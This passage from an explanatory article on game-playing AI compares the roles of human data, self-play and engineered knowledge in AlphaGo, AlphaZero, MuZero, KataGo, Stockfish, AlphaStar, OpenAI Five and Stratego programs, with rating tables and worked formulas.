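| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
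| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

The last row shows how much AlphaGo Zero still relied on search after training. When the program played the network's top choice without searching, its rating fell by 2,130 points. Even so, the network alone was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which combined two networks, rollouts and search across 176 graphics processors.

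AlphaGo Zero also played 100 games against Master with two hours a side and won 89–11. The gap between their ratings is 327 points, which predicts a score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−327/400)) = 0.87

or about 87 wins in 100. Chance alone would move that figure by three or four wins either way, so the match agrees well with the ratings, even though the tournament allowed much less time per move. With the paper's misprinted formula, the prediction would be only 69 wins.

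A score of 100–0 is much less precise. Any lead above about 600 points gives a reasonable chance of winning every game, so a lead of 700 could produce the same score as one of 1,500.

### How much the network design contributed

AlphaGo Lee used separate policy and value networks of an older convolutional type, which passes the board through a stack of pattern-detecting layers. AlphaGo Zero used a single residual network for both policy and value. In a residual network, shortcuts carry information past groups of layers, which makes deep networks easier to train.

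Silver and colleagues tested these two changes separately. They trained four networks, one for each combination of old or new layers and separate or joint outputs, on the same two million games from an earlier run of AlphaGo Zero. They put each network into AlphaGo Zero's search and played the resulting programs against one another. Residual layers raised the rating by over 600 points, and combining the two networks added about 600 more.

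The joint network was slightly worse at predicting professional moves, but it evaluated positions more accurately. It also needed less computation per position, so the program could search more in its five seconds per move. The developers attribute more of the gain in playing strength to the shared training than to the extra search, because training on both tasks led the network to learn a representation of the board useful for both.

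Together the two changes added about 1,200 points. A program with that lead wins 99.9% of its games and would win 100 in a row about nine times out of ten, so the new network design alone could have produced something close to the 100–0 score. Every network in this test learned from AlphaGo Zero's self-play games, so none of the difference came from dropping human data. The same changes might have helped AlphaGo Lee more or less than they helped these networks.

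The 100–0 score nevertheless became the most prominent evidence for learning without people. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reported it with a comment by the computer scientist Satinder Singh that systems based on reinforcement learning "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise". AlphaGo Lee had also used reinforcement learning, so the match did not compare reinforcement learning with reliance on human expertise.

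### AlphaGo Master, the closest comparison

Master is more informative because it had the new network design and the new training loop but still used human data. The AlphaGo Zero paper's Methods section lists what separated the four versions:

| | Fan | Lee | Master | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Human games | Human games | Human games | Random weights |
| Hand-made input features | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
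| Rollouts | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Network | Separate, convolutional | Separate, convolutional, larger | Joint, residual | Joint, residual |
| Search in the training loop | No | For the value network | Yes | Yes |
| Chips used for playing | 176 GPUs | 48 TPUs | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs |

AlphaGo Master was rated 1,119 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee, and AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points above Master. More than three-quarters of the improvement from Lee to Zero thus came while DeepMind was still using human games, expert features and rollouts. In DeepMind's announcement, Silver and Hassabis credit "the algorithmic change" for most of AlphaGo Zero's power and efficiency. The ratings fit that claim if the change means putting search inside the training loop, since Master had that too, but they don't support crediting most of the gain to the absence of human data.

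Even the remaining 327 points don't measure the effect of the human games alone. AlphaGo Zero also lacked Master's rollouts and its hand-made features, such as the number of empty points next to a group of stones and whether a "ladder" (a chase across the board) would capture it. Both had helped the original AlphaGo. When Silver and colleagues gave its policy network only the stones and the recent moves, the program won 34% of its games against the full version, a loss of about 115 Elo points. A version that averaged the value network with rollouts won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of them. These aids may have become useless, or even harmful, once the network was much better, because rollouts take time and their crude policy plays badly. If they still helped Master, AlphaGo Zero's other differences gave it an advantage of more than 327 points. The Methods section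 also doesn't give the depth of Master's network or its training time, so the 40-day AlphaGo Zero may have had a bigger network or more training.

Accounts of how Master began differ too. According to the Methods section, its initial weights came from training it to imitate human games. But in May 2017, during Master's match against Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, Silver said in a talk in Wuzhen, China, that it had trained entirely on its predecessors' self-play games. Andy Okun reported the talk for the American Go Association. The two statements could describe different stages or versions of the program. Either way, Master depended at least indirectly on human data, because its predecessors had learned from human games.

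The smaller AlphaGo Zero overtook the network trained only on human games in less than a day. According to GeekWire, AlphaGo Zero needed 21 days to match Master, the version that beat Ke Jie, which had learned from both human games and self-play. Without Master's training time for comparison, that figure can't show whether starting from human games saved DeepMind any work.

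## AlphaZero, MuZero and the open engines: do human games hold a player back or speed it up?

After AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind left human games out of its board-game programs and began to remove other kinds of human knowledge. AlphaZero dropped the Go-specific parts of the method, and MuZero searched without using the game's rules. DeepMind didn't train a second version of either program that started from human games, so the results don't show whether starting that way would have helped. Later evidence comes from open-source engines, whose developers published the resources their training used, and from chess models trained on human games.

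### What AlphaZero removed

AlphaGo Zero used the symmetries of the Go board to turn each training position into eight equivalent examples. During search, it also presented the board to the network in a random orientation, so that errors tied to one orientation tended to average out. AlphaZero used neither technique in any of its three games, including Go.

AlphaZero predicted the expected result instead of the probability of winning, since chess and shogi allow draws. A position that leads to 30% wins, 60% draws and 10% losses has an expected result of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. AlphaZero also dropped AlphaGo Zero's 55% test for new networks and always used the latest network to generate training games. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that the developers changed only the exploration noise and the schedule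 for lowering the learning rate between the three games.

In Go, AlphaZero won 61% of its games against the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, a lead of about 78 Elo points. Silver and colleagues conclude that a general method can match one that used symmetry to multiply its data by eight. But in their preprint, AlphaZero's Go run produced 21 million games, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million, so extra self-play may have made up for the missing symmetries. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaZero* by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), describes the program as the strongest player in history in each game. The Go match could not establish this because the 40-day AlphaGo Zero did not take part.

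### The matches against Stockfish and Elmo

AlphaZero's chess opponent was Stockfish 8, which had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). Stockfish scored a position by adding up hand-written features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, which its developers had weighted partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. It combined these scores with alpha-beta search, which skips lines of play that provably cannot affect the choice of move. Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, used a similar search.

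DeepMind published the results of a 100-game match in December 2017 and of a 1,000-game rematch a year later. The Elo leads in the table are calculated from the scores, counting a draw as half a win.

| | First match | Rematch |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's resources | 64 threads, 1 GB of hash memory | 44 processor cores, 32 GB of hash memory, endgame tables |
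| AlphaZero's resources | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 processor cores |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's share of the points | 64% | 57% |
| Implied Elo lead | 100 | 52 |
| Shogi against Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 91.2% of games won |

Stockfish's supporters objected to the conditions of the first match, which Klein called "closed-door" in *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*. In a comment that Pineta reposted on Lichess in *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*, Tord Romstad, one of the engine's original developers, argued that a fixed minute per move disabled its code for deciding when to spend extra time on a position. He also complained that DeepMind had used a year-old version with far more search threads than anyone had properly tested. A critic, Collados, pointed out in The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) that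 most competitions give each player a fixed amount of time for the whole game. According to chess24, others thought Stockfish had too little hash memory, which stores positions the engine has already analysed.

The rematch dealt with most of these complaints. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) reports that AlphaZero also beat a newer development version of Stockfish by almost the same margin. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and Stockfish pulled ahead only when it had 30 times as much time as AlphaZero. The two programs used different kinds of chip, so no match could have given them equal hardware.

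AlphaZero's lead in the 1,000-game main match was nonetheless only about half as large as in the first match of 100 games. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. The conditions of the first match may well have hurt Stockfish, but longer thinking time also leads to more draws, which shrink the gap in score between strong programs.

Stockfish did better with an opening book, a stored collection of recommended first moves. It won a substantial number of games in which AlphaZero played Black, but AlphaZero still won the match. The book's effect is hard to measure because DeepMind had added some randomness to AlphaZero's openings to avoid repeated games, and Silver and colleagues say this caused some of AlphaZero's losses. AlphaZero had found all twelve of the most common human openings in its own training games.

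These matches compare a self-taught player with programs built largely from expert rules, so they are weak evidence about the value of recorded human games. Two earlier chess programs that learned to evaluate positions, both listed by Silver and colleagues, allow a rough comparison. DeepChess trained on expert games and reached a strong grandmaster level, while Giraffe trained by self-play and played about as well as an international master, one title below. This suggests that human games were the better training data in chess, but only weakly, because the two programs also had different networks and inputs, and neither used AlphaZero's method of training a policy on the results of its own search.

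### MuZero's learned model of the game

AlphaZero used a simulator of the rules to find the position after each move it considered. MuZero learned to do without one. Its search works as follows:

1. One network turns the recent board positions into a hidden state.
2. A second network takes this hidden state and a possible move, and computes a new hidden state.
3. A third network reads the new state and gives move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position.
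4. The search repeats the last two steps to look further ahead.

To train the networks, Schrittwieser and colleagues took a position from a self-play game and ran the second network through the five moves that followed. They trained all three networks together to reduce

L = Σ_{k=0}^{5} (reward error_k + value error_k + policy error_k) + c‖θ‖²

The three errors measure how far the predictions after k moves are from the reward the program received in the real game, the final result, and the move probabilities that the search found at that point. The last term is the same penalty on large weights as in AlphaGo Zero. In board games the developers left out the reward term, because the only reward is the result.

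MuZero's search excludes illegal moves only at its first move. The networks quickly learned to give later illegal moves almost no probability, because such moves never occurred in the training games. The search can also continue past checkmate, so the developers trained the networks to keep predicting the same result after the game ended.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Its learned model still worked well in Go when the program searched for ten seconds a move, although it had searched for only about a tenth of a second a move in training. For each board game, the developers used 1,000 TPUs to generate games and 16 to train the networks.

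MuZero's designers still used their knowledge of the rules to decide what the network should see. In Go and shogi it received the last eight positions, but in chess they raised this to 100 so that it could predict draws correctly. A chess game can be drawn after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, and eight positions would not show how close a game was to that limit. Someone who did not know the rule would have had to discover that the network needed a longer history.

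Across 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was about 20 times a human tester's, counting only points above what random play earns. But it scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the tester scored 4,753, or in *Pitfall!*, where the tester scored 6,464. Random actions rarely earn points in these two games, so the program had almost nothing to learn from.

### The cost of starting from nothing

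AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but it had 5,000 chips generating games, and a single chip would have needed more than two years to do the same work. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) repeated the Go experiment at Facebook with 2,000 Nvidia V100 graphics processors. Its program became superhuman in nine days and played about 20 million games against itself in the full run. An earlier prototype won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

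The prototype also beat Leela Zero, another open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero's method, by 980 games to 18. Volunteers had generated Leela Zero's training games on their own computers over several years. A sister project, Leela Chess Zero, did the same for chess.

KataGo, which started from random play and used no human games, greatly reduced the compute needed for self-play training. Wu (2019) reports in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that it overtook ELF OpenGo's final version after 19 days on fewer than 30 V100 GPUs.

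| System | Processors generating games | Training time | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | 5,000 TPUs | 9 hours | 5 TPU-years |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 5,000 TPUs | 12 hours | 7 TPU-years |
| AlphaZero, Go | 5,000 TPUs | 13 days | 178 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 V100s | 13–14 days to the final version | 74 GPU-years |
| Leela Zero | Volunteers' computers | Several years | At least ten times KataGo's, by Wu's estimate |
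| KataGo (2019) | About 27 V100s, including network training | 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years |

The AlphaZero totals here are the number of chips multiplied by the training times in the 2018 paper. Wu gives only 41 TPU-years for Go, which corresponds to three days on 5,000 chips. Silver and colleagues say a first-generation TPU evaluates positions about as fast as an Nvidia Titan V, a close relative of the V100, so the TPU and GPU totals are roughly comparable.

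KataGo's developers continued training it past 1.4 GPU-years. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, which describes a way to defeat KataGo with otherwise weak play, reports that its later networks took over 15,000 GPU-days to train (2022), or about 41 GPU-years. Reaching superhuman strength no longer required much computation, but further improvement still did.

### The Go knowledge that KataGo brought back

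Many of KataGo's compute savings came from general changes to the training method. One deals with a conflict between training the value and training the policy. Each game gives only one result to train the value, so it helps to play many quick games, but the policy improves only if the search is thorough enough to correct it. Wu had KataGo search thoroughly on a random quarter of the turns and quickly on the rest, and recorded only the thorough searches for training.

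At the start of training, a thorough search used 600 simulations and a quick one used 100. A hundred turns took about 25 × 600 + 75 × 100 = 22,500 simulations, instead of the 60,000 needed to search every turn thoroughly. For the same computation, KataGo could play 2.7 times as many games, while the number of thorough searches fell by only a third.

Other savings came from knowledge of Go. AlphaZero's network learned only who had won, but a Go result depends on which player owns each of the 361 points at the end. KataGo also predicted the owner of every point and the final score. For ownership, training reduced

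−w_o Σ_l Σ_p o(l,p) log ô(l,p)

where o(l,p) is 1 if player p ends up owning point l and 0 if not (0.5 if the players share it), ô is the network's prediction, and w_o sets the weight of this task. If the network gives Black a 90% chance of owning a point that White ends up with, that point adds −log 0.1, or 2.3, to the sum before weighting. A correct prediction at 90% adds only 0.1. When KataGo loses because it misjudged one corner, the large errors are therefore in that corner, whereas AlphaZero's network had to work out over many games which part of the board was responsible.

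Wu tested the techniques by leaving them out of shorter training runs, which still reached about the strength of human professionals. The ownership and score targets made learning noticeably more efficient until the end of those runs, long after the network must have learned the basics. Game-specific input features also sped up learning significantly, and the general and Go-specific techniques all contributed similar amounts.

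This supports the view that human knowledge gives a player a head start, since KataGo reached a given strength with less computation. It doesn't show that AlphaZero's simpler method would have stopped improving at a lower level. The features may still be useful even after longer training. Tian and colleagues found that ELF OpenGo was slow to learn to read ladders and never fully mastered them, whereas a simple program can follow a ladder to its end and give the network the answer.

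This knowledge came from Wu's understanding of how Go is scored and which facts about a position are easy to compute, not from recorded games. KataGo still had to learn good moves through self-play.

### Stockfish's self-taught teacher

Two open chess engines, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, met in the final of TCEC's fourteenth season, which ended in February 2019. Stockfish won by a single game, with ten wins, nine losses and 81 draws. That margin is too small to show that either engine was stronger. Leela had started from random play and had caught up with Stockfish, which its developers had refined by hand for years.

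Stockfish's developers responded in 2020 by adding their own neural network, a type called NNUE that Yu Nasu had designed for shogi. Neural networks had previously been too slow for alpha-beta search, which examines millions of positions a second. NNUE avoids most of the calculation because each move affects only a few pieces. When a knight moves, the program subtracts the numbers for its old square from a running total and adds those for the new one. Only the small layers that follow need a full calculation.

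The network learns to predict a score for each position instead of copying a human move. Training commonly mixes an engine's evaluation with the result of the game:

target = λ × (engine's expected score) + (1 − λ) × (game result)

The training target for Stockfish's network is a weighted average of the engine's evaluation and the game's result, with weight λ on the evaluation. If the engine expects 0.70 points, the game ends in a draw (0.5) and λ is 0.75, the target is 0.65. At first the evaluations came from Stockfish's own search, which used hand-written rules, so the network was trained on expert knowledge that search had improved. The developers later used many positions from Leela Chess Zero's self-play games, along with Leela's evaluations. In 2024 they removed the hand-written evaluation from Stockfish.

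Stockfish beat Leela Chess Zero by nine games in TCEC's nineteenth season, in 2020, and by six in the next. It kept winning the championship through at least 2024. The most successful approach in these tournaments therefore combined alpha-beta search, which programmers had refined over decades, with a fast neural network that had learned partly from Leela, an engine trained by self-play. Stockfish's success is evidence that human engineering of the search helps, but not that training on human games does.

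### Learning from weak players' games

The engines show that a player can become superhuman without human games. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang and colleagues tested the separate question of whether human games hold back a model that imitates them. They trained chess models on games between weak players and found that the models could outplay those players, but only if the players made different mistakes and the model chose its moves at a low sampling temperature.

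Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most likely move. If a move has probability p_i, the model plays it at temperature T with probability

p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

At T = 1, the model plays each move as often as the people did. As T approaches 0, it always plays the most common move, which amounts to a vote among the players. Suppose only 40% of players find the best move in each of two positions. In the first, the mistakes are spread over three other moves, at 25%, 20% and 15%. In the second, 45% make the same mistake, and two other moves get 10% and 5%.

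| Chance that the model plays the best move | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.1 | T close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes spread out | 40% | 56% | 99% | 100% |
| Most mistakes the same | 40% | 43% | 24% | 0% |

In the first position, the model plays far better than the average person it learned from, but in the second, a low temperature makes its play worse. If players mostly make different blunders, a low temperature can make a model much stronger, because over a long game it avoids errors that each player makes only occasionally.

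Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as the removal of errors, and they found no evidence that it produces new abstract reasoning. If nobody in the data played a strong move, a model trained this way has no example of it to learn from. Pure imitation therefore limits how well the model can play, but the limit can be well above the level of the average player. It depends on what most players do in each position and on whether anything else, such as search, can correct the model's choice.

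In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues trained a network on positions from human games played online, using Stockfish's evaluations of the possible moves instead of human judgments. The network plays without search, yet it reached grandmaster level in fast games against people. It remained weaker than Stockfish.

This is close to the experiment missing from the AlphaGo Zero paper, in which a strong search would have labeled human positions. It suggests that positions from ordinary human games are good enough to train a very strong player, and that using human moves as labels limits an imitator. But the two chess projects also differed in their networks and amounts of data, so comparing them can't show how much of the gap comes from the labels. The labels also came from Stockfish after it had learned from Leela's self-play, so some of what the network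 learned originated in a program that had never seen a human game.

### When human games still matter in Go and chess

Human games limit how strong a player can get when it trains only by imitating people who tend to make the same mistakes. Self-play or search can remove the limit, as they did for AlphaGo.

Human games can still save time early in training for a developer with little computing power. The saving is now small in Go, where several people have used Wu's code to train programs from scratch to strong amateur level in days on a single graphics processor. A program that learns from human games can reach that level at once, but it still needs much longer training to match the best engines.

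Human games appear to be unnecessary for reaching the top level, since ELF OpenGo, KataGo and Leela Chess Zero all became superhuman without them. But none of these projects compared its program with an otherwise identical one that started from human games and then trained by self-play for just as long, so a human start might still save some computation or slightly change the program's final strength.

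Recent work has not filled this gap. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still presents AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game player can be both general and strong. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) assumes self-play and studies how best to use limited computation for it. It warns that the methods KataGo uses to save computation may not carry over to chess, because finishing more long Go games and searching more chess positions may each require a different division of computation.

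## AlphaStar: human replays where random play does not get started

Random play gives a program far less to learn from in StarCraft II than in Go or chess, so DeepMind returned to human data for AlphaStar. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe the program in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* and report how much weaker it became as they removed the human data.

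### The exploration problem

A StarCraft II player starts with a small base and a few workers, gathers resources, constructs buildings and trains an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. Both players act at the same time, and neither can see enemy units unless their own units are nearby. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions. For each action, AlphaStar chooses what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before looking at the game again. There are about 10^26 possible choices for each action, compared with about 250 in Go.

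Many of these choices bring a benefit only much later. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a program that has learned to fight with ground units. If it starts building aircraft and uses them badly, it loses more often, so training pushes it back towards ground units. To discover that aircraft are useful, it would have to gather the right resources, put up the right buildings, produce the aircraft and fly them well, all before receiving any reward for doing so.

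A rough calculation shows how unlikely that is. Suppose the plan needs only 20 correct actions in a row, and a random player gets each one right one time in ten. The chance of completing it is (1/10)^20, or 10^−20. Each AlphaStar agent trained on about 50,000 steps a second for 44 days, which is 1.9 × 10^11 steps. If every one of those steps began a new attempt, the expected number of successes would be

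1.9 × 10^11 × 10^−20 ≈ 2 × 10^−9

or one success in about 500 million training runs. Real games are more forgiving, because several orders may work and a wasted action may do no harm. On the other hand, real plans run to far more than 20 actions, and one in ten is generous with 10^26 possibilities. StarCraft II also lacks the dice that helped TD-Gammon explore.

*StarCraft II* (2017), which introduced the software that connects learning programs to the game, suggested using replays of human games "to bootstrap or complement reinforcement learning", and AlphaStar used them for both purposes.

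### Imitation, a penalty for drifting, and build orders

DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate people, using 971,000 replays from players with a match-making rating (MMR, the game's version of Elo) above 3,500, the top 22%. It trained a separate policy for each of the game's three races, Terran, Protoss and Zerg, which have different units and buildings. It then trained these policies further on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200. This raised the Protoss policy's win rate against the game's built-in "elite" bot from 87% to 96%.

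Reinforcement learning started from these policies, with a reward for winning. Throughout this stage, the developers also penalised the agent for moving away from the imitation policy. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which can be written

Σ_a p_human(a) log( p_human(a) / p(a) )

where p_human(a) is the imitation policy's probability for action a and p(a) is the agent's current one. Suppose the imitation policy builds an aircraft factory 10% of the time in some situation and does something else otherwise. If the agent's probability of building it falls to 1%, the divergence is 0.14. If it falls to 0.01%, the divergence is 0.60, and it keeps growing as the probability approaches zero. An agent can therefore come to prefer ground units, but it pays a rising price for giving up aircraft altogether.

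The replays also supplied complete strategies. The developers summarized each replay in a statistic called z, which lists the first 20 buildings and units the player made, in order, and the units, buildings, effects and upgrades that appeared during the game. In training, a main agent often received a randomly chosen z as an extra input and earned bonus rewards for following it. One bonus depended on how many insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn the agent's build order into the human one. The other depended on how many entries differed between the two lists of units and upgrades. Each type of bonus was active a quarter of the time. An agent given an aircraft strategy could earn reward for making the right buildings long before it could win a game with aircraft. When AlphaStar played people online, it received no z and chose its own strategy.

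Choosing what to put in z also took knowledge of StarCraft, as the developers acknowledge. They picked openings and army composition because these distinguish one human strategy from another.

### Taking the human data away

Vinyals and colleagues tested each use of the replays in a simpler setting, Protoss against Protoss on a single map. They estimated each rating from 11,000 full games and gave a rating of zero to a bot that never acts.

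| Training | Elo rating | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No human data | 149 | |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 | +787 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation policy | 1,020 | +84 |
| The same, with the penalty for drifting | 1,400 | +380 |
| The same, with z as well | 1,540 | +140 |
| Built-in "very easy" bot, for comparison | 418 | |
| Built-in "elite" bot, for comparison | 603 | |

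Without human data, the agent did slightly better than one that did nothing and much worse than the "very easy" bot. When the replays served only as a starting point, reinforcement learning added just 84 points, far less than the original AlphaGo's policy had gained from a similar start. In StarCraft II, most of the benefit of reinforcement learning depended on continuing to use human data during training, to keep the agent close to human play and steer it towards human strategies.

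The gaps are hard to convert into win rates. On the usual Elo scale, a 380-point lead means winning 90% of games. The paper presents two formulas for its own scale as roughly equal, but they give 72% and 83% for the same lead. The developers also added the penalty before z, so the table can't show how much z would have contributed without the penalty.

The choice of test opponents can hardly explain a score of 149, since a simple scripted bot got 418 in the same test. The opponents may still have favoured agents trained on replays. They came from AlphaStar's own training and included agents that specialised in chosen strategies, such as getting flying units early. An agent that had invented its own style might have scored below its real strength against them.

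The length of training is a bigger limitation. These runs stopped after 10^10 steps, a little over two days at 50,000 steps a second, compared with 44 days for the full system. The developers call the discovery of new strategies "intractable with naive self-play exploration methods", but their experiment shows only that self-play had made little progress after a short run. They also didn't test other substitutes for human data, such as hand-made rewards for gathering resources or destroying units.

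### The league, and why self-play goes in circles

Suppose an early attack beats a player who spends everything on economic growth, strong early defences beat the attack, and a player who concentrates on growth beats one who overspent on defences. A program that trains only against its latest version could learn to attack early, then to defend, then to concentrate on growth. Each version would beat the one before, but the program would then go back to attacking early.

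AlphaStar's training produced almost 900 saved players. Among them, Vinyals and colleagues counted around three million cycles of three players in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time.

One remedy is to train against all earlier versions equally, but the agent then wastes many games on opponents it always beats. AlphaStar's training used harder opponents more often, giving each past player a weight of (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's chance of beating that player and p is a constant. If p is 2 and the agent beats three past players 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, and it plays them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games.

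The league also contained agents whose job was to find weaknesses in the others:

| Type of agent | Number | Opponents | Restarts from the imitation policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents (35% of games); past players, especially difficult ones (50%); forgotten opponents and old main exploiters (15%) | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or their past versions if it rarely wins | Each time it adds a copy of itself to the league |
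| League exploiter | 6 | All past players, especially difficult ones | 25% of the time after adding a copy |

An exploiter needs only one trick that beats a main agent, which then has to learn to counter it. The restarts gave the replays another role, because each restarted exploiter began its search from human play. DeepMind (2019) explained when it announced the results that every agent in the league started from imitation.

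In the simpler test setting, pure self-play was only slightly weaker than an even mix of self-play and games against past players, at 1,519 Elo points compared with 1,540. But it forgot more, with an average win rate of 46% against whichever past version was hardest for it to beat, compared with 71% for the mix. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,824, a large gain but only about a fifth of the difference between using all the human data and using none.

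### Ratings against people

DeepMind tested AlphaStar anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service. With imitation alone, it reached an average rating of 3,699, higher than 84% of ranked players. The players it had copied were all rated above 3,500, so it ranked near the bottom of that group, despite the extra training on games by much stronger players. One likely reason is that an imitator's small mistakes lead it into situations good players rarely face, so the replays contain few examples of how to recover.

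After 44 days of league training, AlphaStar was rated 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. All three ratings were in Grandmaster, the game's highest league, and above 99.8% of ranked players. Reinforcement learning had taken the program well past most of the people it learned from, but unlike the Go programs, it was not superhuman. The best players are typically rated around 7,000, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025). The Protoss agent would win about 10% of its games against such a player, by the rating formula Vinyals and colleagues used. The result doesn't show whether human data held AlphaStar back, since the developers never trained a full league without it.

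The final version also played only 30 games with each race, mostly against people who didn't know they were playing AlphaStar. The developers note that these games don't measure how well it would do against someone who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses.

### Limits on speed and sight

In December 2018, an earlier version had beaten the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each, in matches DeepMind made public the following month. That version could see details across the visible map without moving a camera and had looser limits on how quickly it could act. Players objected to both advantages, since precise control of many units in several places at once can win battles without better strategy. A prototype that used a camera lost to MaNa in a further game.

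DeepMind required the 2019 version of AlphaStar to move a camera around the map and limited it to 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. It also reacted with a delay. By the game's own count, which differs from the one DeepMind used for its limit, the Protoss agent averaged 187 effective actions a minute, compared with 165 for its human opponents. Its peak rate was 587 a minute, compared with 1,814 for people.

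The camera made play harder. Imitation agents that used it won 87% of games against the elite bot, while those without it won 96%. Halving the number of actions allowed by the speed limit lowered the agent's rating by only four Elo points, but doubling the number lowered it by 129. The developers suggest that faster agents spent more of their training on controlling units precisely and less on learning varied strategies.

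Wünsch said that the final version felt "very fair", though he was a co-author of the paper and had advised DeepMind on the limits. Unlike a human player, AlphaStar could still select any group of units anywhere on the map, and it received information that people have to infer or remember, such as how soon an enemy unit could attack again. The developers say that it did not seem to exploit its extra freedom in selecting and targeting units, and they credit the human data for this. If they are right, the replays made AlphaStar play more like a human as well as better.

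### OpenAI Five: designed rewards in place of replays

OpenAI trained a program, OpenAI Five, to play a similarly difficult game, Dota 2, without any human replays. In Dota 2, two teams of five "heroes" fight to destroy a building in the other's base, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the latest version of the program played against itself in 80% of training games and against older versions in the rest.

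OpenAI still used human knowledge in other ways. At the start of the project, team members who knew the game designed a reward that included points for events such as collecting resources and heroes dying. They subtracted the other team's reward from each team's own, so that both teams could not gain at once. The extra rewards were important for successful training, and they gave the program feedback on its progress long before a game ended. Hand-written scripts also decided the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities, which Berner and colleagues compare with AlphaStar's use of build orders from human replays. OpenAI also simplified the game by supporting only 17 of its 117 heroes.

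In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 games that human teams abandoned.

Training took ten months and about 770 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at 10^15 operations a second). Much of this went into adapting the program to changes in its design and in the game. A second program, trained from scratch with the final design, took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days and won over 98% of its games against the first. Berner and colleagues write that AlphaStar matched or slightly exceeded the scale of their training, so human replays did not make AlphaStar an alternative that needed much less computing.

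OpenAI Five played broadly like people. For instance, it learned to concentrate resources on its strongest heroes. But it moved heroes around the map more often than people do and used powerful abilities more readily. Its developers think the reward they designed probably influenced its style, so these similarities are not clear evidence that self-play alone rediscovers human strategy.

### Stratego: hidden information without human games

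Hidden information does not by itself make human data necessary. In the board game Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces, whose types stay hidden until they fight, and tries to capture the opponent's flag. There are more than 10^33 ways to arrange one side. But players move one piece at a time, and even a random player can capture the flag by chance. To win at StarCraft II, a player has to destroy every enemy building, which is much harder to do by chance.

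Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained DeepMind's DeepNash from scratch, without search. They point out that earlier systems had used past opponents, designed rewards or expert data to keep self-play stable. DeepNash instead changed the reward so that self-play would settle down. For an action a, the player's own part of the change is

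new reward = reward − η log( π(a) / π_ref(a) )

where π is the current policy, π_ref is a reference policy, and η sets the strength of the adjustment. (The opponent's corresponding term has the opposite sign.) Suppose the reference plays heads and tails equally often in a coin-matching game, η is 0.2, and the current policy has drifted to 90% heads. Playing heads now costs 0.2 × log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.12, while playing tails earns a bonus of about 0.32. This pulls the policy back before it can swing from one extreme to the other. Once it settles, it becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. AlphaStar's penalty also held the policy near a reference, but its reference came from people.

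DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website and reached third place among its players. Ataraxos, which Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) presented in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, also started from scratch and did much better. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, four draws and one loss. Its main training run took a week on 16 Nvidia H100 processors and used roughly one five-hundredth as much computation as DeepNash's.

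Training penalised Ataraxos for departing from a random choice of piece and move, and gradually relaxed the penalty. Relaxing it too fast brought quick early gains, but then the program stopped trying varied moves, learned little more and often became easy to exploit. A second network learned to predict the opponent's hidden pieces, so Ataraxos could search ahead from plausible arrangements. Self-play supplied the correct answers for training this network because the program had access to both sides' pieces.

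Human play still makes sense as a reference when a program has to cooperate with people, as in the negotiation game Diplomacy.

### Strategy games after AlphaStar

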